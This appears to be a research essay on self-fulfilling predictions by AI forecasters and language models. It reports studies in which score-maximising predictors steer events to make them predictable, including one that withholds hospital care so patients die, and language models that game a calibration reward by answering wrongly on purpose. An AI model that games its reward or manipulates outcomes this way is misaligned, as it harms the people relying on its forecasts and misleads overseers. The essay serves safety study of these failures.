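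Two predictors can also arrive at a self-consistent answer together if each receives the other's forecasts. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own system about semiconductor prices. Each system predicts as though nobody will read its own answer, but accounts for people reading the other's. If one gives an answer that isn't self-consistent, the other corrects it, and the corrections end only if they reach a self-consistent answer.

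Maxwell gave the prize, which had grown to $110 with interest for his delay, to a commenter called Bunthut. Bunthut had described a predictor whose crude model of itself as a paperclip-maximiser is self-fulfilling.

### An oracle that has no picture of itself

These cases also weaken a safety proposal Byrnes had made a few months earlier. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes (2019) proposed a question-answering system whose world-model gives no special status to the system itself, its parts or its effects. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project was using that machine, but it would not identify that project as itself. Users would ask it for the most likely scenario in which someone cures cancer within ten years, then carry out the treatment themselves. Byrnes argued that such a system could not set out to manipulate anyone, because it would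 have no information that its calculations affect the world.

Byrnes noted that newspapers would soon report the cure, and that the system would then model the famous oracle in Mexico as it models anything else. If it were next asked about Alzheimer's disease, it might describe scientists learning the treatment from that oracle. Its answer would then depend on its third-person guess about what the oracle would output. He thought this guess was very unlikely to include manipulation, but he recommended asking for a cure found by people with no access to any AI oracle.

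One critic in the comments replied that nobody knows how to build such a system. Two of Byrnes's own examples, a descendant of GPT-2 and an algorithm modelled on the human neocortex, could well develop self-models, because a system that affects the world predicts it better by accounting for its own effects. Another critic pointed out that evolution has no self-awareness and still produces organisms that preserve themselves and gather resources. Byrnes answered that evolution stumbles on useful behaviour and then repeats it, whereas he was worried about planning in advance, which requires a system to represent the link between its calculations and the world. Another comment described selection of the kind he had set aside, in which some forecasting projects outlast others because they happen to give answers that keep them running.

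Within weeks Byrnes replaced the proposal. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019) he called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" and thought that removing information about the system's own reasoning might make it worse at modelling the world. He proposed instead that developers fix the training data and their order in advance, allow no learning afterwards, and ask only about worlds without advanced AI. He later added that he was no longer excited about this direction. Rubi and Johannes still consider an oracle unaware of its own existence preferable, but very hard to build. Developers would have to find and remove the self-model or censor the training data, and a system might work out that it exists just from the fact that machines can make predictions.

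Even a perfect version would not keep the oracle from giving self-fulfilling answers, because it could still read about other forecasters, or about the oracle in Mexico. To work out a self-consistent answer on its own, a predictor has to represent how people respond to a published forecast and estimate what that forecast will be, but it doesn't have to represent the forecast as its own. If people keep repeating the question and telling the predictor its last answer, that answer replaces the estimate. A predictor needs to represent itself as the source of the answer only if it chooses by comparing what would follow from each answer it could give.

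## When the accuracy score ranks the self-consistent answers

A *score-maximising predictor* compares what would follow from each answer it could give and selects the answer with the best expected score. Although its builders gave it no goals concerning startups or banks, it still has a basis for choosing among self-consistent answers, because some outcomes are easier to forecast than others.

### Extreme answers score better

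For a forecast that affects its own event, the expected Brier loss becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

At a self-consistent answer the first term, the error, is zero, so the loss equals the uncertainty of the outcome, p(1 − p), which is largest at one half and zero at 0 and 1. In the startup example, the loss is 0.09 for the answer 0.1, 0.16 for 0.8, and 0.09 for 0.9. A predictor that compared only these three answers would reject 0.8 and find 0.1 and 0.9 tied.

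Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under every strictly proper scoring rule, a self-consistent answer lying between two others has a worse expected score than at least one of them. This is because the expected score of a correct forecast, plotted against p, curves upwards like a bowl. The tie between 0.1 and 0.9 is less general, and arises because the Brier score treats an event and its absence alike.

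For the lamp, f(p) = p, so the expected loss of any answer p is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an answer of one half, 0.0475 for 0.95, and zero for 0 or 1. A score-maximising predictor will therefore make the lamp either certain to light or certain to stay dark, and both outcomes get the same score.

### Better scores for incorrect forecasts

A score-maximising predictor need not give a self-consistent answer. If the reaction function is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the only self-consistent answer is 0.6, which has an expected loss of 0.24. Announcing 1 raises the true chance to 0.8, which makes the forecast wrong by 0.2 but the outcome more predictable. The expected loss is then 0.04 for the error plus 0.16 for the remaining uncertainty, or 0.20 in total. In general, the expected loss from announcing p is 0.3 − 0.1p, so the score improves as the forecast rises and is best at 1.

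Small exaggerations usually improve the predictor's score. When the predictor moves its forecast slightly away from a self-consistent answer, the penalty for error is smaller than the change in uncertainty, because the penalty grows with the square of the move while the change in uncertainty is roughly proportional to it. In the example, moving from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.0025 for error but removes 0.0125 of uncertainty.

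This reasoning fails only in special cases, such as when f is flat at the self-consistent answer, or when that answer is exactly one half and the scoring rule is the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for smooth scoring rules and reaction functions drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring answer has zero probability of being self-consistent unless it assigns some outcome a probability of exactly 0. They also prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reaction functions whose only self-consistent answer scores worse than some other answer.

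The table applies the Brier loss to the examples so far, and to a hospital example explained below.

| Example | Self-consistent answers with the lowest loss | Their loss | Best-scoring answers overall | Their loss | True chance after announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup succeeds | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 or 0.95 |
| Bank run | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.054 | 0.946 |
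| f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Lamp lights | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Patient dies | none | – | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The startup example remains tied, but a score-maximising predictor would tell the founder that success is either impossible or certain, and both are false. In the bank example, allowing incorrect answers breaks the tie. The best reassuring forecast is about 0.03, with an expected loss of 0.078, while forecasting that a run is certain has an expected loss of 0.054. The newspaper's AI system would therefore cause a run because readers react slightly more predictably to alarm than to reassurance.

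The hospital example comes from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025). An intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. No forecast for these patients is self-consistent, because any forecast above 70 per cent lowers their risk to 20 per cent and any other leaves it at 90 per cent. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 per cent, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care. Nine in ten of these patients then die, but the predictor scores better than it would with any forecast that got them extra care.

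### How large the errors can be

The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a single probability and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most the steepest slope of f multiplied by the forecast's distance from one half. If moving the forecast by 10 percentage points moves the true chance by at most 2, the slope is 0.2 and the error can't exceed 10 percentage points. Under the logarithmic score, the limit would be about 4.5 points. Their calculations show that some reaction functions reach these limits for slopes up to one half.

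Steeper slopes shrink the largest errors because the true chance follows the forecast more closely, but the forecast can then be very far from the self-consistent answer. In the earlier inflation-style example, the event would have a chance of 0.3 if the forecast had no effect, and the forecast has a strength of 0.99. Announcing 0.3 would be exactly right and have an expected loss of 0.21. Announcing 0 lowers both the true chance and the expected loss to 0.003. The forecaster's record would then look almost perfectly accurate, even though its forecasts had nearly eliminated an event that would otherwise have happened three times in ten.

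Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear reaction functions. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. This error was above 0.138 in a quarter of those runs. The best-scoring forecast's average distance from the self-consistent answer was 0.152. These are toy reaction functions, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the reactions of investors or depositors, but the results suggest that sizeable errors can occur without a carefully chosen example.

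### Changing the scoring rule

A better scoring rule could reduce the errors. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to correct as the designer likes, provided the designer knows a limit on the slope of f. Under these rules the score rises exponentially with the forecast, so the penalty for a small misreport is far larger at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for a misreport near two thirds and a few cents for the same misreport near one half. The researchers prove that every rule with this accuracy guarantee has similarly uneven penalties, and that no rule can give the guarantee when there are three or more outcomes.

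Even where these rules work, they still rank the self-consistent answers. An exponential rule that rewards higher numbers would lead the predictor to give the founder a chance of success close to 0.9. If she asked instead how likely her startup is to *fail*, the same rule would lead it to give a chance of failure close to 0.9, and her company would probably fail because of how she worded the question.

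Boeken and colleagues suggest grading only the error, (p − f(p))², and leaving out the uncertainty. This takes more than one outcome to estimate. A grader could give ten similar founders the same forecast, count how many succeed, and correct for the small sample. On average, a correct forecast then gets a penalty of zero, however uncertain the event. Predictable outcomes no longer have an advantage, so 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all score equally well, although 0.8 gets a worse score than the other two under the ordinary Brier score.

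### Which training methods reward influence

This matters only if developers produce score-maximising predictors. Stop-gradient training, which moves a forecast towards the observed outcome without giving credit for changing that outcome, isn't designed to produce them. But developers could easily use a method that is. For example, a system could try many forecasts, record the average score for each, and then give the forecast with the best average. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that these averages include the effect of the forecast's influence on events. After the system had advised enough founders, announcements of 0 and 1 would have the best averages. Developers who tried many training set-ups and kept those with the best live scores would also be selecting for influence.

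Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran early experiments on this with systems much smaller than today's language models. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers that were zero on average, so its best forecast was zero for both. But if it forecast more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero in the next round. The learner could therefore make the first number easier to predict in the next round by making a worse forecast in the current one.

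Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. The result often changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners were scored the same way as before, but the replacement step favored those that had made their own future questions easier. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more common.

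A second test shows that an outer competition isn't necessary. In each round, a learner chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but earned it a full point in the next round. The researchers designed the learner to consider only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. One version kept a running average of the reward that followed each action. It usually repeated its previous action, so its cooperative rounds tended to follow other cooperative rounds, and the average wrongly credited cooperation with points it had earned by cooperating in the round before. In three of five runs, this version kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

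Krueger and colleagues largely prevented both failures by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier manipulation. The remedy didn't work well in their simulation of a news site, where recommendations changed what readers liked and which readers stayed. There, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders and larger changes in the readership. The extra changes appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that weak learners may pass a test that stronger ones would fail.

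A recent experiment with language models comes closer to the lamp example. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions and state their confidence in each answer. Each model forecasts whether its own answer is correct, and it can influence the outcome by choosing what to answer. A small model, Qwen 2.5, answered 0.03 per cent of easy mathematics problems correctly when the Brier score was its only reward, and 95 per cent when it was trained to be correct instead. Models trained on hackable rewards like this one learned to give answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is a perfect forecast because the answer is wrong.

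The score was tied between certain success and certain failure, as it is for the lamp, so a correct answer given with complete confidence would have scored just as well. But the model could answer only some questions correctly and could fail on all of them, so failure scored better overall because of the model's limited ability.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had already addressed this danger by proposing a reward of one point for a correct answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A model that has a chance c of being right and states c as its confidence expects a reward of c − c(1 − c), or c², so it always gains by improving its chance. If the squared error counts twice, the expected reward becomes c(2c − 1), which is negative whenever c is below one half. In that case, the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose with a confidence of 0, which earns a reward of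 0.

Tan and colleagues also tested this second reward. On one set of reading questions, accuracy was 53 per cent on the easy questions and 10 per cent on the hard ones, compared with 63 and 21 per cent after training for correctness alone. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since the model should give up mainly where it is likely to fail. But accuracy barely changed on one set of mathematics problems and fell almost to zero on another.

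These results show that training on a proper score can lead a language model to bring about an outcome because it is easy to forecast. Tan's models controlled the event through a separate answer, and their stated confidence had no effect on whether that answer was right, so the results don't show a model influencing people through a published forecast.

### Setting predictors against each other

Asking for conditional forecasts, which restored a single correct answer in the social-distancing example, doesn't by itself make a score-maximising predictor honest. Suppose a hospital asks for the chance of death with and without extra care, then chooses the option with the lower forecast. Honest answers of 20 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without it lead the hospital to give the care, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.16. If the predictor instead claims that 95 per cent would die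 with extra care, the hospital withholds it. The false forecast is then never tested, and the predictor is scored only on its honest forecast of 90 per cent, for an expected loss of 0.09.

Boeken and colleagues analyse a remedy that rewards the predictor according to how well things turn out for the user, with a small bonus for accuracy. But this rewards the predictor for outcomes, and the user has to specify in advance how good each outcome would be. Hudson proposes instead that two or more predictors compete, each scored on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An outcome that is easy to forecast is easy for all of them, so a predictor gains nothing by steering the user towards it.

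Suppose two predictors forecast that 95 per cent would die with extra care. The hospital withholds the care, both forecast the result equally well, and each scores zero. But either could do better by honestly forecasting 20 per cent. Under one of Hudson's rules, the hospital considers only the most favourable forecast for each option, so it would then give the extra care. The honest predictor would have a loss of 0.16 and its rival a loss of about 0.72, so the shared false forecast is unstable because either predictor could gain 0.56 by abandoning it. A falsely optimistic forecast fails too, since the hospital would act on it and the honest predictor would score better.

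Hudson proves that with this arrangement, the user takes the best option in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson also shows that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition guarantees this result, so developers are unlikely to get the guarantee by accident.

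Hudson (2024), in an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, tested the idea in a small simulation. A user with randomly generated preferences chose among eight actions based on a model's forecasts. Hudson deliberately gave the models credit during training for influencing the choice. Without competition, they became very accurate about whichever action the user took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving.

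In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the credit for influence did. Randomly switching off parts of the network made the forecasts differ, so the method tolerated some disagreement between the predictors, a case the proof doesn't cover. Hudson has not yet shown that the method works outside this toy environment.

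Competition removes the reward for making the world predictable, but it doesn't favor one self-consistent answer over another. Two competing predictors each score zero whether they both forecast 0.1 to the founder or both forecast 0.9. In Hudson's design, the user makes that choice by comparing honest forecasts for different actions.

### A taste for predictable outcomes

A score-maximising predictor comes much closer to having a goal than the program that announces the first self-consistent number it finds. A single ranking by expected loss explains its answers about the startup, the bank, the lamp and the hospital, and would still explain its answers if the reaction functions changed. The ranking depends on what would happen after each announcement. In that sense, the predictor prefers outcomes it can forecast well.

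This preference is peculiar because, under the Brier score, it doesn't depend on what the outcome is. If the founder asks about failure instead of success, the ranking of possible futures stays the same. The preference also covers only the events that the grader scores. A predictor graded on whether the startup succeeds has no reason to make the founder's health or the price of her shares more predictable, unless these help determine whether the startup succeeds.

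The predictor's preference can be harmful even though it is indifferent to content. The predictor favours whichever outcome it can make most certain, and in the hospital that was death. Hudson, citing earlier work on predictive models, warns that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one". A predictor with enough influence over the events it forecasts could improve its score efficiently by destroying things.

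But the preference doesn't always determine an answer. The founder's predictor has the same expected loss, 0.05, whether it announces that failure is certain or that success is, and the lamp's predictor can choose light or darkness with no loss. Something other than accuracy has to break these ties.

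## When priors and training history pick the answer

Ordinary training only moves a network's forecasts towards observed outcomes, and doesn't involve comparing what would follow from different answers. The accuracy score therefore doesn't favour one self-consistent answer over another, so which one the network gives depends on its starting point and what happens during training.

### Training that gives no credit for influence

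A training program decides which way to move a forecast by computing a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the forecast changes. For a forecast that affects its own event, the expected Brier loss changes at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The first term comes from the forecast's error. The second comes from the forecast's effect on how uncertain the event is. *Stop-gradient training* keeps the first term and drops the second, so it treats each outcome as a fixed piece of data even if the forecast helped to produce it. Ordinary gradient descent on live outcomes does this automatically, because the program sees only what happened and has no information about f.

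In the earlier example, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the only self-consistent answer is 0.6. The full rate is −0.1 at every forecast, so a program that followed it would push the forecast up to 1. A program that followed only the first term, p − 0.6, would move the forecast towards 0.6 from either side and stop there.

Treutlein and Hudson prove in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that, in general, the resting points of such training under a strictly proper scoring rule are exactly the self-consistent answers. If training rests at p, no other report would score better against the outcomes that p produces. Those outcomes have probability f(p), and the best-scoring report for a fixed probability is that probability, so p must equal f(p).

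They also describe the result as a game between two parts of one system, in which one part sets the forecast to match the system's beliefs and the other sets those beliefs to match what the forecast would cause. At least one part can improve its score unless both hold the same self-consistent number. If the first part moved first and allowed for the second part's response, the system would be a score-maximising predictor.

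The proof doesn't rank the self-consistent answers. In the startup example, training can end at 0.1 or at 0.9, depending on where it begins. Changing the scoring rule doesn't help choose between them. In Oesterheld and colleagues' general formula, the training signal for a single probability is (f(p) − p) times a positive factor that depends on the rule. The factor is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the logarithmic score. With small enough steps, the factor affects how fast the forecast moves but not where it ends up.

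A forecaster doesn't have to settle on one answer. Treutlein and Hudson compare a forecaster's score with the best expected score on the same outcomes, given the probabilities that produced them. The average shortfall goes to zero over time if and only if the average forecasting error does. A system that alternated between telling one founder 0.1 and the next 0.9 would have no shortfall.

Treutlein and Hudson consider this kind of predictor safer than a score-maximising one, because its forecasts are accurate and it doesn't select among them to serve a goal. But they note that this helps only if the self-consistent answers it might reach are safe. In the bank example, training that starts from a forecast above 0.6 leads to a forecast of 0.9 and very probably a bank run.

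### Why the prediction argument failed

For the lamp, f(p) = p, so there is never an error to correct and stop-gradient training has an expected signal of zero everywhere. If a predictor starts at 0.2, training does not, on average, push it away from 0.2.

For much the same reason, *Predictors as Agents* withdrew its claim that training favours predictable futures. Suppose a model can bring about either of two futures, A and B, by predicting it, and currently predicts A 70 per cent of the time. A then happens 70 per cent of the time, so training pushes the model towards the 70/30 split it already has. This is true even if the model describes B well and A badly. Training will improve its description of A, but won't make it predict B more often.

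The logarithmic score shows why. Let w be the probability the model gives to A, and let L_A and L_B be the losses from describing the details of each future badly. While A happens 70 per cent of the time, the expected loss is

−0.7 log w − 0.3 log(1 − w) + 0.7 L_A + 0.3 L_B.

This is lowest at w = 0.7, whatever L_A and L_B are. The loss from describing A badly is weighted by how often A happens. Stop-gradient training treats that frequency as fixed, so lowering w doesn't reduce the weighted loss. A score-maximising predictor would treat the frequency as something it could change, and could improve its score by moving towards B.

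The author still expected simpler futures to gain weight in the mix, because a network's structure and training make some patterns easier to learn. Even a small bias could matter a great deal if it compounds. If each round of retraining on the latest outcomes raised the odds of B by 1 per cent because B is simpler, the model's share of B would rise from 30 to about 54 per cent after 100 rounds, and to about 98 per cent after 500. The bias would favour B even if A were just as predictable.

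### An algorithm that reaches the worse answer

Before the retraction, a commenter gave an explicit algorithm that settles on an answer that scores worse than another available one. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device for answering questions about programs that may consult it. A program queries the oracle on whether the program's own chance of outputting 1 is above 0.3. The program then outputs 1 with probability 0.9 if the oracle returns yes, and outputs 0 if it returns no.

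Both answers are self-consistent. Always answering "no" makes the program's output certain, which allows a perfect score, while always answering "yes" leaves a 10 per cent chance of a 0. A predictor that maximised its score would therefore choose "no".

The commenter's algorithm starts with an oracle that answers yes half the time and simulates a million runs of the program. About 45 per cent of them output 1. Since 0.45 is above 0.3, the correct answer is yes, and the algorithm moves the oracle 1 per cent of the way towards always answering yes, from 0.5 to 0.505. After about 390 such rounds, the oracle answers yes more than 99 per cent of the time. If it had started below one third, fewer than 30 per cent of the runs would have output 1, and the algorithm would have moved it towards no, the better-scoring answer.

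The essay's author objected that gradient descent adjusts the whole network, including whatever process inside it finds self-consistent answers, and so would favour processes that find high-scoring ones. The commenter replied that a network for this problem could be a single adjustable number, which would move just as the oracle does. The objection does apply to training that keeps the networks with the best live scores, but gradient descent alone doesn't compare networks by their live scores.

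### A learner that counts its own answers

A forecast moves even when its training signal averages zero. It rises a little each time the lamp lights and falls each time the lamp stays dark. The effect of these chance outcomes depends on how much weight the learner gives to each new one.

A learner that predicts by counting outcomes might start with prior counts of 7 for A and 3 for B, as though it had already seen ten outcomes. Each time someone asks what will happen, it outputs A or B at random, in proportion to the counts. Whatever it outputs comes true, and it adds one to that count. The chance that its next answer is A rises to 8/11 (about 0.73) if its first answer is A, and falls to 7/11 (about 0.64) if its first answer is B.

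Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. An urn contains balls of two colours, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* (2020) shows that the expected share of a colour after the next draw always equals its present share. For the learner, A's expected share therefore stays at 70 per cent, as the retraction implies.

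Any single learner will probably settle on a share other than the average. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the standard result that the share converges to a random limit. With starting counts of 7 and 3, this limit follows a beta distribution with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. There is a 9 per cent chance that B, initially the less likely answer, permanently becomes the more common one.

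Early answers have the most influence on the eventual frequency. The first ten account for half of its variance, and the first ninety for nine-tenths. Economists call this "lock-in". If a thousand identical copies of the learner ran separately, they would settle on a thousand different frequencies, only because they happened to sample different answers early on.

The stronger the prior, the less chance affects the final frequency. Starting counts of 700 and 300 give the same initial forecast, but the standard deviation of the final frequency is only about 0.014. With the original counts, if each answer enters the data ten times, perhaps because ten websites report the outcome, the standard deviation rises to about 0.32, and most learners end up almost always answering A or almost always answering B.

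An auditor who saw only the learner's answers couldn't tell whether it had discovered a frequency or created one. Pemantle shows that the probability of a sequence of draws depends only on how many there are of each colour, not on their order, so the answers look exactly like tosses of a biased coin whose bias was fixed in advance.

Many training programs give recent outcomes more weight than a counting learner does. Suppose the forecast always moves 1 per cent of the way towards the latest outcome. Its average across many runs is still 0.7, but its random movements never become small enough for it to settle between the two extremes. It drifts until the learner almost always gives the same answer, which is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3.

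### When the reaction is not neutral

Pemantle describes a more general urn, in which the chance of drawing red is a reaction function f(x) of the share of red, x. If f is continuous, the share converges to a value where f(x) = x. It has a positive chance of converging to a stable one, but no chance of converging to an unstable one if draws near that value remain random.

For a learner that forecasts the startup's success from its record with similar founders, this rules out 0.8 and leaves 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose it starts with 7 successes and 3 failures. Smooth correction from 0.7 would take its forecast down to 0.1, but if the first six founders succeed, the forecast rises to 13/16, or about 0.81, and correction then moves it towards 0.9. The answer therefore depends on early outcomes as well as the starting point, unlike in the table of repeated corrections.

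The 70/30 case also stops being neutral if users ask the model three times and act on the majority answer. The chance that they act on A is then f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.784 when p = 0.7. Taking a majority makes the more common answer even more common here, although it is a sensible precaution against a fluke answer. Pemantle uses the same function as an example and finds that the share always ends up at 0 or 1.

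### Kosoy's drift towards the reliable answer

In the model Vanessa Kosoy gave in reply to Maxwell, a small difference in how reliably the two predictions come true eventually determines which one the learner makes. If the learner predicts A, A happens 99 per cent of the time and B happens otherwise. If it predicts B, B always happens. The learner samples its predictions because it couldn't write out the probability of every possibility for something as complicated as a president's speech. It assumes that A has a fixed chance of happening each time, whatever it predicts, and estimates that chance from the outcomes.

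Kosoy concludes that the learner will end up predicting B almost every time, provided its prior doesn't rule out any range of frequencies. If it predicts A with frequency p, A happens with frequency 0.99p, so the estimate can match the outcomes only if p = 0.

This doesn't contradict the result about stop-gradient training, because zero is the only self-consistent forecast of how often A happens, so training has no others to settle on. The model shows that a small change can break the 70/30 tie. When both predictions always come true, every frequency is self-consistent, but if one of them fails 1 per cent of the time, only one frequency is.

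But the drift can be extremely slow. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) studies urns in which drawing one colour can add balls of another but not the other way round. Kosoy's model with a counting learner is an urn of this kind. Janson's theorem implies that after n answers the count of A grows in proportion to n^0.99, so its share shrinks only as n^−0.01. The share halves only when the number of answers grows by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

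The table compares learners that start with a 70 per cent chance of predicting A.

| Learner | Both predictions always come true | A fails 1 per cent of the time, B never |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every outcome, starting from 7 and 3 | Share of A settles at a random value, 0.7 on average | Share of A tends to 0, but still averages 0.62 after a million answers |
| Moves 1 per cent of the way towards each outcome | Ends up with all A (70 per cent chance) or all B (30 per cent) | Share of A tends to 0, its average halving about every 6,900 answers |
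| Maximises its expected score | Certain A and certain B tie | Predicts B from the start |

Over any realistic period, early accidents would matter far more than reliability for the counting learner. But the learner that weights recent outcomes more heavily could drift most of the way within a few tens of thousands of answers.

All three learners in the last column move toward the same answer, and the first two would move toward A instead if A were the prediction that never failed. These two have no estimate of how reliable each prediction is and no representation of the fact that their predictions affect anything. They drift toward B because a failed prediction of A adds an observation of B to their data, while a prediction of B never adds an observation of A. Someone who saw only the learners' behaviour might still conclude that they preferred reliable outcomes.

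Changing the leak shows how this drift differs from ranking outcomes by reliability. Suppose that A fails 1 per cent of the time and B fails 2 per cent of the time, and that each failure produces the other outcome. A score-maximising predictor would always predict A. The counting learner would settle on A only two-thirds of the time, which is the solution to p = 0.99p + 0.02(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives A. If both failed equally often, however rarely, it would settle at one-half, whatever its prior counts.

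Suppose there is a third outcome, C, and predictions of B and C always come true, while predictions of A sometimes fail and produce B. B then gains all of the share that A loses and C gains none, even though B and C are equally reliable, because A's failures all produce B. Whether this kind of drift could still count as a goal depends on what a goal requires, which the learning rule alone doesn't determine.

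Training a model with a rule that gives no credit for influence doesn't guarantee that the model will be indifferent to influence. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a trained model may pursue some other objective when it meets new kinds of questions. Kosoy describes a more extreme case, in which one of the hypotheses in a learner's prior is itself an intelligent agent with its own aims. This hypothesis could predict correctly until the learner gave it a high probability, then make a prediction designed to change the world in the agent's favour. If the prediction came true as a result, the learner would count it as further evidence for the hypothesis.

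## Language models that continue their own text

The learners in these examples are much simpler than anything people use, but a language model does something similar whenever it writes. Developers first train it on existing documents, such as books, news articles and code. The model receives the beginning of a document and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training raises the probability it gives to the token that comes next in the document. This stage is called pretraining, and a model that has had no further training is called a base model. A base model is a predictor in the plainest sense, because it was trained to predict documents that its forecasts couldn't change.

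### How a forecast becomes text

To make the model write, a program draws one token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and adds it to the end of the document. The model then forecasts the next token of the longer document, and the cycle repeats until the text ends. A base model gets no separate signal showing which tokens a person wrote and which the program drew.

Suppose an old letter breaks off after "My favourite colour is". The writer had a favourite colour, so a model's forecast of the next word can be right or wrong. Now suppose the document reads "Asked for its favourite colour, this language model answered", and that model is the one completing it. If it gives "blue" a probability of 0.7, the answer is blue 70 per cent of the time. The same holds for any other probability, so any forecast is correct. Pretraining doesn't determine which forecast the model makes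 either, because it graded the model only on documents that came from elsewhere. The model's probabilities must come from whatever the sentence resembles in those documents, such as interviews with people or stories about robots.

The program also affects the answer. Developers can lower a setting called temperature, which makes the most probable token even more likely to be drawn. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so if the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.7, the answer is "blue" every time.

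Each draw also changes the probabilities of later text. For example, a model may be continuing a dialogue with an unnamed financial adviser, whom it treats as cautious with probability 0.7 and bold with probability 0.3. A cautious adviser would advise against a certain investment 90 per cent of the time, and a bold one 20 per cent of the time, so the model gives "against" a probability of 0.69. If the program draws "against", the probability of a cautious adviser rises to 0.91. If it draws "in favour", that probability falls to 0.23, and the adviser will probably be bold for the rest of the dialogue. As with the urn, the probability of a cautious adviser still averages 0.7 over many runs, but in single runs it moves towards 0 or 1. The adviser's temperament here results from a random draw, whereas in a transcript of a real conversation the advice would be evidence of a temperament the person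 already had.

### Text that an AI probably wrote

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask what would happen if a very capable model inferred that it was continuing its own text. They treat such a model as a predictor of the world whose "camera" is the procedure that collects its training documents. If the model infers that it is predicting itself, then "essentially any output is a valid prediction", and developers can guarantee very little about what it will write.

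Whether a model reaches that conclusion depends on how realistically it writes and how well it recognises its own text. It may do so quickly if it is better at recognising its own text than at writing realistic text, but if its writing is indistinguishable from real documents, it cannot tell the two apart. Hubinger and colleagues expect recognition to be easier, because some things are easier to check than to produce. For example, it is easy to multiply two primes to check that they are the factors of a very large number, but finding those factors may be infeasible. A model that imitates an expert may therefore write a paragraph and then, on reading it back, give a low probability to an expert having written it.

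In one suggestive example, a version of GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article on the future of AI and ended by saying that "an AI writer" had written it. When the researchers asked for the author at the start of the article instead, the model gave the name Sophia. The model's own paragraphs may have shifted its forecast of who was writing. But the researchers point out that its developers had also trained it to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. They add that a credit line at the end of an article may itself suggest an AI author.

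As AI improves, it becomes more reasonable for a predictor to infer that unusually good work came from an AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Asking a predictor for unusually good work therefore increasingly means asking what an AI would write. If that AI is similar to the predictor, the predictor's own answer is good evidence about the answer it is trying to forecast. Hubinger and colleagues note that this could be true even when the question is about a world without the predictor, as long as that world contains similar systems.

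They doubt that developers can hide from a capable model the fact that it wrote something. They are more hopeful about training a model to continue any text as though it had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it. The model's forecast could then be right or wrong again. They also expect companies to work on the problem for commercial reasons, because a model that predicts only that it will write whatever it writes is useless. Developers could instead reward predictions that lead to outcomes people want, but they think that amounts to building an agent instead of a predictor.

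Hubinger and colleagues assume that a pure predictor optimizes each forecast separately, and doesn't write an easy opening to make the rest more predictable. Its text can still become more predictable as it continues. They mention that an early OpenAI base model tended to repeat itself when run at temperature zero. This is probably because a phrase that has appeared three times in a row is likely to appear again, so each repetition makes the next more probable, without the model comparing possible continuations.

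### Can a model forecast its own answers?

A person can ask a model how it would answer a question, then ask it that question in a separate conversation. The forecast doesn't affect the answer, so the forecast can be wrong. Researchers can therefore test self-prediction, which bears on the earlier dispute over whether a network could model its own outputs.

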